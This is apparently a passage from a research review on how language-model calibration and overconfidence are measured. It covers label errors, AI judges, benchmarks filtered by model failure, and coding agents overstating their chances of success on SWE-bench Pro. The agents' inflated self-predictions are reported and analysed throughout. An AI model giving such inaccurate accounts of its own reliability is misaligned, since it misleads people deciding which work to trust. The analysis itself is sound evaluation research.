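Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They tested eight confidence measures on four models and four datasets, and included response length as a baseline. Length was competitive with the confidence measures when answers were labeled by rules based on word overlap or similarity, but came last when AI judges supplied the labels. The ranking of the other measures also changed. Studies that used different matching rules may therefore disagree about the best confidence measure even if the models behaved the same way.

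An AI judge used in place of the matching rule may share the tested model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and states 85% confidence. If a judge without a reference answer accepts all of the model's right answers and half of its wrong ones, observed accuracy is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 85%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident by 15 points. The model is also likely to be most confident in the mistakes that the judge shares, if both learned them from the same widely repeated sources.

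Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used one model to check another's labels. A language model wrote short messages for which a given answer was correct, and a second pass that wasn't shown the intended answer had to choose the same one. A model from a different family later disagreed with 3.5% of the labels on 1,065 test items. The small decision model they were testing got 39.9% of those disputed items wrong, so disputed labels account for at most 1.4 points of its 13.1% error rate. The 1.4 points don't include any labels that both labelers got wrong.

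### Estimating the true gap

The most direct correction is to have experts relabel random samples of the answers marked right and the answers marked wrong. Then

true accuracy = A(1 − r) + (1 − A)w

True accuracy can be estimated as A(1 − r) + (1 − A)w, where A is the observed accuracy, r is the share of sampled passes that are really wrong, and w is the share of sampled fails that are really right. Suppose 846 of 1,000 answers pass. Experts recheck 100 of the 154 fails and find 35 right, then recheck 200 of the passes and find none wrong. Estimated true accuracy is 0.846 + 0.154 × 0.35 = 0.90. The error rate among all the passes could still be as high as about 1.5%, so true accuracy could be a little over a percentage point lower.

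This method allows error rates to vary with confidence, but it assumes that the experts are right. The experts should not see the model's confidence or the original label. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong takes less work, but it can only raise measured accuracy, so it can only make a model look less overconfident.

Software that searches for mislabeled examples creates a similar problem. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George et al., 2025) describes methods that flag a label when a trained model is confident that it is wrong. This can be a good way to clean training data. But using a model's own confidence to remove suspicious questions from its test would remove the model's most confident mistakes along with the label errors.

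A researcher who cannot relabel anything can take α and β from another audit and solve the first formula for a:

a = (A − β) / (1 − α − β)

With an observed accuracy of 0.846 and no false passes, a false-fail rate of 6% gives a true accuracy of 0.90. Rates of 3% and 10% would give 0.87 and 0.94, so a fairly small error in α can make several points of overconfidence appear or disappear. The rates may also differ between models. A wordier model will have a higher α under ROUGE-L, and β depends on which mistakes a model makes.

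A cruder approach needs only an upper limit, e, on the share of all labels that are wrong, because the true gap must lie within e of the measured one. In the study of eleven models, the average gap was nine points, so an error rate below 9% could not remove it, however the errors were distributed. A rate like MMLU's would be too low. The accuracy of a single confidence bin could be off by much more than e, because all the errors could be in that bin. If 3% of the labels are wrong and the top bin holds 30% of the answers, its accuracy could be off by 10 points.

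Researchers can also correct each bin's accuracy and then compute ECE as usual. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, develops methods of this kind for medical images, where doctors often disagree about the right label. In the simplest case, a random choice among k classes replaces a share ε of the labels, and

true accuracy in a bin = (observed accuracy − ε/k) / (1 − ε)

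If ε is 0.2 and there are four classes, a bin with a true accuracy of 90% has an observed accuracy of 77%. Adjusting a calibrated model's confidence to fit the noisy labels would lower it from 90% to 77% in that bin, making the model underconfident by 13 points.

The correction assumes that error rates are the same in every bin. Chibane and colleagues distinguish label noise that is completely random, noise that depends only on the true label, and noise that also depends on the example. An annotator's slip of the finger is random, but examples that people find hard to classify produce noise that depends on the example, and the correction does not hold for it.

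There is evidence that real label errors vary with confidence. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question texts, the models' average confidence on those questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, so the models had been somewhat less sure of their answers to the faulty versions. Suppose the false-fail rate is 6% overall but only 2% among answers with 99% confidence. A calibrated model's observed accuracy at that level would be 97.0%, and correcting it with the overall rate would give 103%. An impossible value like this exposes the mistake, but in the middle of the scale the same mistake would go unnoticed. To avoid it, researchers have to relabel a sample from each confidence bin.

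### Noise in the training labels

Wrong labels in training data can make a model underconfident, which is the opposite of their effect in a test. A model trained on noisy labels learns how often its best answer matches the label, which is less often than that answer is right. Suppose there are three options, the best answer is right 95% of the time, and 20% of the training labels are switched at random to one of the other two. The best answer then matches the label only 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 76.5% of the time. A model that learns this rate will be underconfident by 18.5 points on a test with correct labels.

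Khan and Misri tested the effect of wrong training labels on their decision model, which reads a message and gives a probability for each of several options. They changed some of the labels on its 2,818 training examples and left the test labels alone. After training on the original labels, the model was 86.9% accurate and somewhat overconfident, with an ECE of 7.0 points. Switching 10% of the training labels at random had no detectable effect on accuracy, but switching 20% lowered it by 3.4 points and switching 40% by 8.7. Switching 20% to the option the model was most likely to confuse with the right one lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. In every run with noisy labels, the model's average confidence was below its accuracy.

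Each of these results comes from one training run. The experiment also can't show how much of the underconfidence came from learning wrong labels in the main training, because the training program then adjusts the model's confidence using a held-back tenth of the examples, which had the same share of wrong labels. This adjustment would lower the model's confidence even if the main training had not.

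If the same unreliable process labels both the training data and the test, the two effects can cancel. The model in the three-option example would state 76.5% confidence and score 76.5% on the noisy test, so it would look perfectly calibrated even though it is right 95% of the time.

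## Questions selected because models fail them

A study can overstate a model's overconfidence even if every correctness label is right, because the questions may not be representative. Test writers favor questions that people or models get wrong. If a model's confidence reflects how often it is right on ordinary questions of the same kind, it will look overconfident on questions picked because the usual reasoning fails on them.

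### Trick questions for people

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that psychologists had created much of the overconfidence they found in people by choosing misleading questions. In their theory, a person who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger looks for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a team in the top soccer league. In West Germany, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. Someone who has learned this from experience will choose that city with 91% confidence and be well calibrated on pairs drawn at random. But if a tester picks as many pairs where the clue fails as pairs where it works, the same person will be right half the time and look overconfident by 41 percentage points.

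General-knowledge tests favor questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. Test writers are much more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north than whether Berlin or Rome is, because almost everyone wrongly says New York.

To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about city sizes. For the city questions, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 people and asked about every possible pair. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were right 52.9% of the time with 66.7% confidence, a gap of 13.8 points. On the city questions, they were right 71.7% of the time with 70.8% confidence.

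Gigerenzer and colleagues then selected 50 city questions that had proved as hard as the general-knowledge ones. The students looked overconfident again on these questions, although their answers to the full set of city questions showed no overall bias. Benchmark designers do something similar when they keep only the questions that models fail.

Juslin (1994) made the same argument about almanac questions that experimenters had chosen informally, and also found almost no bias on representative ones. Juslin and colleagues (2000) compared 95 groups of people who had answered selected questions with 35 who had answered representative ones. Questions counted as representative only if the study sampled at random from a defined population, such as all the world's countries. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds of question. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions, 9 points below confidence,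 and 72% on the representative ones, 1 point below.

Griffin and Tversky (1992) replied that representative questions were simply easier, so the hard–easy effect could explain why people were less overconfident on them. They also tested people on comparisons between US states. Accuracy was 68% for population, 51% for voting rates and 49% for education, and average confidence was higher than accuracy. Juslin and colleagues objected that regression and the 50% floor on confidence would produce overconfidence at such low accuracies anyway. They compared 29 selected question sets with 12 representative sets, matched for accuracy at 65%. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points on the selected sets and by 5 on the representative ones. Selection therefore increases overconfidence even at equal difficulty, but it doesn't explain all of it.

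Other evidence also suggests that selection is only part of the explanation. In a second experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, the gap on representative questions was 1.8 points with one confidence scale and 3.7 with another, each with a standard error of about 1.2. Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remains when the questions are representative. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, found that people became less overconfident when they judged each of the two answers separately as true or false. The choice of questions can't explain a difference between two ways of asking for confidence.

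Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, described a bias that could produce real overconfidence. In experiments he ran with Griffin, people paid too much attention to how extreme the evidence was and too little to the amount of it. They were too confident when a small sample pointed strongly to a conclusion, and not confident enough when a large sample pointed weakly to one. In some of these tasks the correct probability can be calculated, so the result doesn't depend on choosing questions with surprising answers.

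### What a filter does to a calibrated model

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions with a stated confidence of 80% on each and gets 80% of them right, so it is calibrated. A benchmark designer keeps only the 2,000 questions the model failed and tests it on them again.

If the model repeats its errors exactly when retested on the questions it failed, it scores 0% with 80% confidence. It looks overconfident by 80 points, although it has not changed. If each attempt is a fresh draw with an 80% chance of success, it scores about 80% on the retest, and the filter has no effect.

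Questions usually vary in difficulty. Suppose each attempt is still a fresh draw, but the model's chance of being right is 90% on half the questions and 50% on the other half. It fails more of the harder questions, so they make up five-sixths of those selected for the retest. Its expected accuracy falls from 70% on the full set to 56.7% on the retest. If its confidence matches its chance of being right on each question, its average confidence also falls to 56.7%, and the retest shows no overconfidence. If it states 70% on every question, it was calibrated on the full set but looks overconfident by 13.3 points on the retest.

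For a model that states the same confidence c on every question and was calibrated before the filter,

expected gap = ρ × c

Here ρ is the correlation between the results (right or wrong) of two attempts at the same question. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The formula also works for a second model that wasn't used to filter the questions, provided it has the same accuracy and confidence as the first. ρ is then the correlation between the two models' results. The table shows the effect at 80% confidence.

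| Correlation between results | Accuracy on surviving questions | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40 points |
| 1 | 0% | 80 points |

A new model can therefore look overconfident on questions that an older one answered wrongly, if both learned the same misconceptions. Real models probably fall between the extremes, since the two that Meyer and colleagues tested on trivia repeated some errors every time but not others.

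### Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA

The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tried each question on several leading models before human review. According to Phan and colleagues, exact-answer questions went forward if the models could not solve them, and multiple-choice questions did if the models scored worse on average than random guessing. The organizers encouraged contributors to change a question, for instance by adding more options, if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Over 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this screening, and two rounds of human review reduced these to the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

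SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, used a filter too. Its writers looked for questions that GPT-4 models got wrong.

HLE came out in January 2025. A later revision of the paper by Phan and colleagues gives these results for early models on the final set of questions. Calibration error is again root-mean-square.

| Model | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
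| GPT-4o | 89 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 | 4.6 |
| Grok 2 | 87 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 83 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 82 | 6.6 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 80 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 73 | 8.5 |

With accuracy this low, calibration error mostly reflects the model's stated confidence. A model that always states 90% and is right 3% of the time has an error of 87 points. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design, and attribute the scores above zero to random variation between attempts. Any model that took part in the filter and then scored a few percent nearly always failed again, which is close to the worst case in the table above.

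The filter's contribution to the calibration error is hard to determine. Fewer than one attempt in five got past the models, so a model in the filter could have been right on up to about 80% of the attempts. If it stated 90% confidence on every question, it might have been overconfident by only about 10 points across all submitted questions, but by nearly 90 points on those that survived. It could also have been badly overconfident on both sets, if other models gave most of the right answers. The models' confidence and accuracy on the rejected questions would settle this.

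Phan and colleagues argue that models should recognize when questions exceed their abilities. That is reasonable for questions that look hard, such as one about the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew, but less so for misleading questions that look ordinary, which a filter that selects questions models fail also favors. The students tested by Gigerenzer and colleagues seem to have allowed for trick questions only when they estimated their total scores. On the 50 general-knowledge questions, their estimates were about one answer too low on average, even though their confidence in individual answers was far too high. On the randomly drawn city questions, they underestimated their scores by about 9 answers in 50. Researchers could tell models how the questions were chosen and check whether they make a similar allowance.

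*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, plots accuracy against stated confidence in 15 bins. Accuracy rose with confidence, but the paper concludes that there is a lot of room for improvement.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that most models still had calibration errors above 70 points on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as of September 2025. The paper also disputes that this error measures hallucination, meaning the invention of false answers. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100 points if they are all right.

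In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues published the most recent results that cover several models. Calibration error ranged from 40 to 73 points on the original text-only questions and from 32 to 63 on the corrected ones.

Most of the improvement in calibration since the early models seems to come from more accurate answers. The eight early models averaged 6% accuracy and a calibration error of 83 points. The seven models from 2026 averaged 31% and 56 points on the original questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points and calibration error fell by 27, which is about what one would expect if the newer models stated nearly as much confidence as the older ones. The comparison is rough because most of the early models' results include questions with images.

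### Wrong answer keys survive the filter

A filter that keeps the questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a right answer to one of these is marked as a failure. Suppose 2% of the keys in a pool of 1,000 questions are wrong, and a model is right on 90% of the other questions. It fails 98 of the 980 questions with correct keys, and all 20 with wrong keys unless it happens to make the same mistake as the key. About 17% of the questions the filter keeps (20 of 118) therefore have wrong keys.

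If k is the share of wrong keys in the pool and a is the model's accuracy on the other questions, the share among the survivors is

k / (k + (1 − k)(1 − a))

Filtering concentrates wrong answer keys most when the questions are easy for the model. If the model were right on only 50% of the correctly keyed questions, about 4% of the selected questions would have wrong keys. Requiring more models to fail each question can raise that share considerably. With two models that are each right on 90% of the correctly keyed questions and make unrelated errors, about 67% of the questions that both fail have wrong keys.

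Wrong answer keys can make a calibrated model look overconfident on the selected questions even when its errors are random. Suppose the model in the first example states 90% confidence and its attempts at each question are independent. On the 118 surviving questions, about 88 of its answers are marked right, or 75%, so it looks overconfident by 15 points. On the original pool, the wrong keys would have made it look overconfident by only 1.8 points.

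Human review after the filter should remove some of these questions, but the high rates of wrong answer keys that auditors found in HLE are what one would expect from this process. After Zhai and colleagues repaired the text or answers of some questions, the seven models' average calibration error on those questions fell from 71 to 37 points, and GPT-5.2's fell from 63 to 28.

### Confidence averaged over wrong answers

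Researchers make a related mistake when they average a model's confidence over its wrong answers and treat a high average as proof of overconfidence. This is the same as keeping only the questions the model failed and scoring those same failed attempts, so accuracy is zero by construction.

A calibrated model has to be wrong sometimes when it is fairly confident. If its average confidence is m and the variance of its confidence is v, its average confidence on wrong answers is

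m − v / (1 − m)

When confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, m is 0.75 and v is about 0.021, which gives 67%. The next table compares three calibrated models.

| Spread of stated confidence | Accuracy | Average confidence when wrong | Share of errors with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 100% | 75% | 67% | 4% |
| 80% to 100% | 90% | 87% | 25% |
| 90% to 100% | 95% | 93% | 100% |

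The most accurate of these models is also the most confident when it is wrong, so ranking models by that confidence would penalize accuracy. A claim that a model is "confident when wrong" needs a baseline like the ones in the table, and only confidence above that baseline is overconfidence.

It helps to report confidence on right answers too. In the first row of the table, the model's average confidence is 78% when it is right and 67% when it is wrong, a difference of 11 points. In the study of clinical questions, the average difference for the six most accurate models was only 2.8 points. That small difference is better evidence of a problem than high confidence on errors alone.

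This mistake does not explain the high confidence on HLE, because a calibrated model with 8% accuracy would average at most 8% confidence on its wrong answers. Selecting questions that models fail is the larger concern for HLE.

### Comparisons that a filtered test allows

Models that were not used to filter the questions can still be compared with one another, and this includes all the models that Zhai and colleagues tested, since they are newer than HLE. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same accuracy, but Gemini's calibration error was 16 points higher on the original questions and 17 points higher on the corrected ones, so wrong answer keys probably don't explain the difference. The filter could explain it only if Gemini shared many more errors with the older models used for filtering than Claude did, and would have done much better than Claude on unfiltered questions.

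A comparison between models is also useful if the filter would tend to produce the opposite result. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o mini. The question writers had looked for questions that GPT-4 models got wrong, so if the filter favored either model, it probably favored GPT-4o mini.

Researchers can use a filtered test to compare two prompts or training methods on one model, since both are tested on the same questions. But any change that lowers confidence will tend to look like an improvement. If a model scored 5% on HLE, as some early models nearly did, it would have almost no calibration error if it stated 5% confidence on every question. If it did the same on an ordinary test where it was right 80% of the time, it would be underconfident by 75 percentage points. A new method therefore also needs to be tested on questions not chosen for difficulty, such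 as a random sample of everything contributors submitted before the filter.

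## Agents' predictions of their own success

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Checking its work can take a lot of effort, so a good estimate of its chance of success would help people decide which tasks to give it and which results to accept. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected such estimates for 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines of code across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

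The estimates came from a second agent built on the same model as the one doing the work. Before the task, this agent could read the code and its history but not run or change anything. During the task, it saw the work so far at three checkpoints. Afterward, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). In a last condition, it was prompted to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. The table shows the overconfidence gap in percentage points.

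| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| After 25% of the steps | +32 | +65 | +31 |
| After 50% of the steps | +28 | +58 | +10 |
| After 75% of the steps | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After the task | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After the task, looking for bugs | +26 | +40 | +20 |

The abstract highlights agents that succeed 22% of the time but predict 77% success. Both figures are for Gemini, which made this prediction after the task. Its 55-point gap is the fourth largest of the 18, and the three larger ones are also Gemini's. The median gap is about 35 points. The abstract also describes all results as showing overconfidence, but Claude was underconfident at the last checkpoint.

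Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17% during the task, ending below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell by 46 points on the tasks Claude went on to solve and by 38 on those it failed, so spotting failures does not explain why the gap between estimate and success rate shrank. Looking for bugs also lowered GPT's estimates by similar amounts on solved tasks (11 points) and failed ones (12 points). It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more on failed tasks than on solved ones, but the differences were not significant.

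Two of the paper's other results are weaker than they look. Kaddour and colleagues report that 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those on solved tasks were below 30%. High average confidence alone would produce this asymmetry, so the asymmetry is not separate evidence of overconfidence. In a test with 25 tasks, GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, which Kaddour and colleagues call self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91% against 72%, so GPT's patches may have been better.

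### Faulty tests, luck and hard tasks

Faulty tests can make an agent look overconfident by rejecting correct solutions. If Gemini's true success rate matched its 77% estimate and the tests accepted no incorrect solutions, they would have had to reject about 71% of its correct solutions (1 − 22/77) to produce its 22% pass rate. The same calculation for the other two models' estimates after the task gives a little over half.

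OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated review flagged 27.4% of them as broken, and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. The next table applies the higher figure to the estimates made after the task. The middle column assumes that runs on broken tasks are always marked as failures and that each model's true success rate is the same on broken and sound tasks. The last column assumes that every run on a broken task was really a success.

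| Model | Measured gap | Gap with equal true success rates | Gap if every run on a broken task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +39 | +21 | +5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +55 | +44 | +21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +34 | +20 | 0 |

In the worst case, Gemini is still overconfident by 21 points. A random sample of 100 tasks could contain a higher share of broken tasks than the full set, perhaps 43%, but Gemini would still be overconfident by 12 points. The worst case removes nearly all of the gap for GPT and Claude, but it is very unlikely because each model would have to solve every broken task while failing many of the sound ones.

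Tests that pass incorrect solutions would hide overconfidence. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks published on the forum LessWrong, found that overly lenient tests were the most common fault. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. If incorrect solutions passed tests like these, the true gaps are larger than the table shows.

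Gemini's remaining gap is too large to be due to chance. With 100 tasks, the gap has a standard error of at most about 6 points, so the measured gap of 55 points is at least nine standard errors from zero.

Task difficulty is a better candidate explanation. Kaddour and colleagues did not pick tasks that models fail, but SWE-bench Pro is hard. According to OpenAI, the best models' scores on the older SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. An agent that expected to do as well on SWE-bench Pro as on Verified would predict roughly 77%, although nothing shows that Gemini's estimates arose this way. The agent could also read the task, the code and the patch, so it could have noticed that these tasks were harder. This explanation also does not work for Gemini's estimates before the task, which averaged 99%, because no ordinary set of programming tasks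 is likely to be that easy.

Overconfidence can also disappear without models getting better at predicting their own success. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If these models had predicted a 77% pass rate throughout, they would have gone from 54 points of overconfidence to 3 points of underconfidence.

### Coding contracts, trivia and drawings

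A larger study supports the finding that agents are usually overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks in one attempt, and warned them that a failure would be very costly. Every model was overconfident. With this many tasks, chance shifts a measured success rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. Overconfidence was smaller in more capable Claude models but showed no trend with capability in the Llama or GPT models.

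In the second experiment, models could accept or decline each of nine successive contracts, which paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for a wrong one. The prompt defined "correct" as passing all the tests, so the labels matched what the models were asked to predict even if a test was faulty. Models had a 50% chance of success on each contract, but every model's average estimate was still above 50% by the ninth.

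The choice of tasks may account for some of the apparent overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that every model had solved (271) or every model had failed (193), and drew equally from the two groups. If a model correctly expected to solve 60% of ordinary tasks and gave that estimate for every contract, it would look overconfident by 10 points. Models also learned the outcomes only of contracts they accepted, so a model that chose well would see more successes than failures. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, and their ability to tell good contracts from bad ones hardly improved.

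The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and all ten model set-ups were again overconfident. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found make up about 16% of that benchmark, so rejected correct solutions on those tasks could explain at most about 16 percentage points of the measured overconfidence. Tests can also pass incorrect solutions, which makes overconfidence look smaller than it is. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a stricter set of tests that rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Stricter tests can also be wrong, and the researchers who wrote these had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to one particular solution.

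*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people. In three of its five studies, participants estimated their total score both before and after the main round, in which they guessed what 20 sketches showed, answered 22 trivia questions, or answered 30 questions about life at an unnamed university. The last column gives the AUROC of their confidence in individual answers.

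| Task | Participant | Score | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| | ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
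| | Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| | Claude Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

Gemini's result on the sketches is the most extreme. It recognized about one in 20, but its estimate of its score rose from 10 before the task to 14 afterward. Two people marked the guesses by hand and agreed 99.6% of the time, so a scoring failure like the one suspected for Kimi K2 is unlikely.

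In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's news story on the paper, Bittel writes that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterward. The paper's results are more mixed. Claude Haiku's estimates became more accurate in both studies that included it, and Claude Sonnet's did in one of two. On the trivia questions, people's average estimate was nearly right at first but afterward fell below the score expected from guessing.

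The other two studies involved forecasts, and the chatbots estimated their own success more accurately. ChatGPT picked the winners of 66.4% of American football games and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% and estimated 65.7%. In nine Oscar categories, Gemini averaged 6.13 correct picks over 15 runs and estimated exactly 6.13. But all 15 runs covered the same nine awards, so one upset could have changed the result of every run.

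The trivia results have the same weakness. Cash and colleagues ran each chatbot 100 times and acknowledge that the runs are not independent. More runs give a more precise measure of performance on these 22 questions, but little information about how the chatbot would do on others. Even if a model gave the same answers every time, its score would vary with the questions the researchers happened to write, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. ChatGPT's gap of 3.4 questions is not far outside that range, although it counts as overwhelming evidence under the paper's test. Gemini's gap of 13.5 sketches is far too large to explain this way.

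### Why AUROC depends on the tasks

A low AUROC does not necessarily mean that a model has poor self-knowledge. AUROC measures discrimination, which is what some studies are describing when they claim that a model cannot tell its successes from its failures. It is the chance that a random success got higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. If a calibrated model faces tasks that are all equally hard for it, it gives them all the same confidence. Every pair is then a tie and AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random confidence.

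For any calibrated model, AUROC depends only on the spread of its confidence and its average:

AUROC = ½ + D / (4m(1 − m))

Here m is the average confidence and D is the average difference in confidence between two randomly chosen tasks. If confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, m is 0.75 and D is 1/6, so AUROC is 0.5 + 0.167/0.75, or about 0.72. For every model in this table, confidence on each task equals the model's true chance of success.

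| Chance of success across tasks | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0.50 |
| Spread evenly from 60% to 80% | 0.58 |
| Spread evenly from 50% to 100% | 0.72 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.83 |
| 10% on half the tasks, 90% on the other half | 0.90 |

AUROCs from different task sets therefore reflect both self-knowledge and how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The same is true of AUROCs from different models on one set, because tasks that vary widely in difficulty for a weak model may all be easy for a strong one. In the study by Cash and colleagues, people had an AUROC of 0.79 on the sketches and 0.50 on the trivia questions. Each trivia question had two options and people got only 52% right, so most of their answers were probably guesses, which left little difference in difficulty for them to detect. Gemini had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sketches despite its enormous overconfidence.

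Selecting tasks can also raise AUROC. Barkan and colleagues' contracts left out every task that some models solved and others failed, which removed much of the middle range of difficulty. If a calibrated model's chances of success were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, keeping only the tasks below 10% and above 90% would raise its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.97.

Comparing two confidence measures for one model on the same tasks avoids this problem. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) does this for three small coding models on three sets of tasks. One measure used the probabilities of the tokens each agent wrote. Another used a simple predictor trained on the model's internal activity when it chose its actions. The predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the nine combinations of model and task set, and was highest on database queries for all three models.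 It beat the token probabilities in all nine, so internal activity contained information about success that those probabilities did not reflect.

Ties between estimates can also keep AUROC close to 0.5. Suppose 90% of a model's estimates are 100, for successes and failures alike. Then in 81% of the pairs of one success and one failure, both estimates are 100. In another 18%, only one estimate is 100, and it belongs to the success as often as to the failure. AUROC must therefore be between 0.495 and 0.505, however well the other estimates separate successes from failures. Gemini's estimates before the SWE-bench Pro tasks averaged 99%, so its AUROC of 0.53 shows that the stated numbers were useless for choosing tasks, but not that the model had no information about which tasks it would fail.

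Having few successes or few failures makes AUROC imprecise. For a model with no discrimination and no ties, the standard error is

√((n_s + n_f + 1) / (12 × n_s × n_f))

where n_s and n_f are the numbers of successes and failures. Gemini had 22 successes and 78 failures, which gives a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% interval of about ±0.14. With five failures in 100 tasks, the interval would be ±0.26. Wrong correctness labels also pull AUROC toward 0.5 if they are unrelated to confidence.

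### Estimates before and after a task

Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates of their own success tended to distinguish successes from failures better when made before a task than after it, even though the later estimates were based on more information.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
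| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

They suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewing agent and distracts it from how hard the task is. In one example, the agent gave a 45% chance of success before the task because it was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

The spread of difficulty does not bias this comparison, because each model's two AUROCs come from the same tasks. But the sample is too small. According to the text, none of the three differences is significant, although the abstract describes them as "not always significant". Kaddour and colleagues consider the pattern suggestive because it appears in all three models, but if there were no real difference, three independent comparisons would all point the same way a quarter of the time.

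Separate intervals for the two AUROCs are also the wrong test. The estimates concern the same runs, so some of the luck affects both and cancels in the difference. If the two AUROCs have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and their errors have correlation r, then

standard error of the difference = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁ × s₂)

The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.074 and 0.064 for Claude's two estimates. The difference of 0.09 between them would be significant only if their correlation were about 0.8 or higher. A paired test on the existing data would show whether the difference is significant.

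Barkan and colleagues did use paired tests, on five times as many tasks, and their results suggest the opposite. They asked each model for an estimate after every step and again after it had submitted its solution. In four of the ten set-ups, the AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first step. Chance alone would produce such a result in fewer than one of the ten on average. For the Claude Sonnet models, AUROC instead rose early in the task and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and their confidence on tasks they went on to fail slowly caught up.

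Both findings could be right, because the early estimates were based on different amounts of information. The model in Barkan and colleagues' experiment had made one tool call before its first estimate, while the agent in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment could explore the code at length. The later estimates also differed, since one came from the model that had done the work and the other from a separate reviewer.

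The evidence on average overconfidence, which is separate from discrimination, is also mixed. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed asking models for their confidence without an answer to improve calibration. According to Barkan and colleagues, both that study and Cash and colleagues' found many models more overconfident after answering than before. On SWE-bench Pro, however, only GPT was more overconfident after the task, by 4 points, while Gemini was less overconfident by 22 points.

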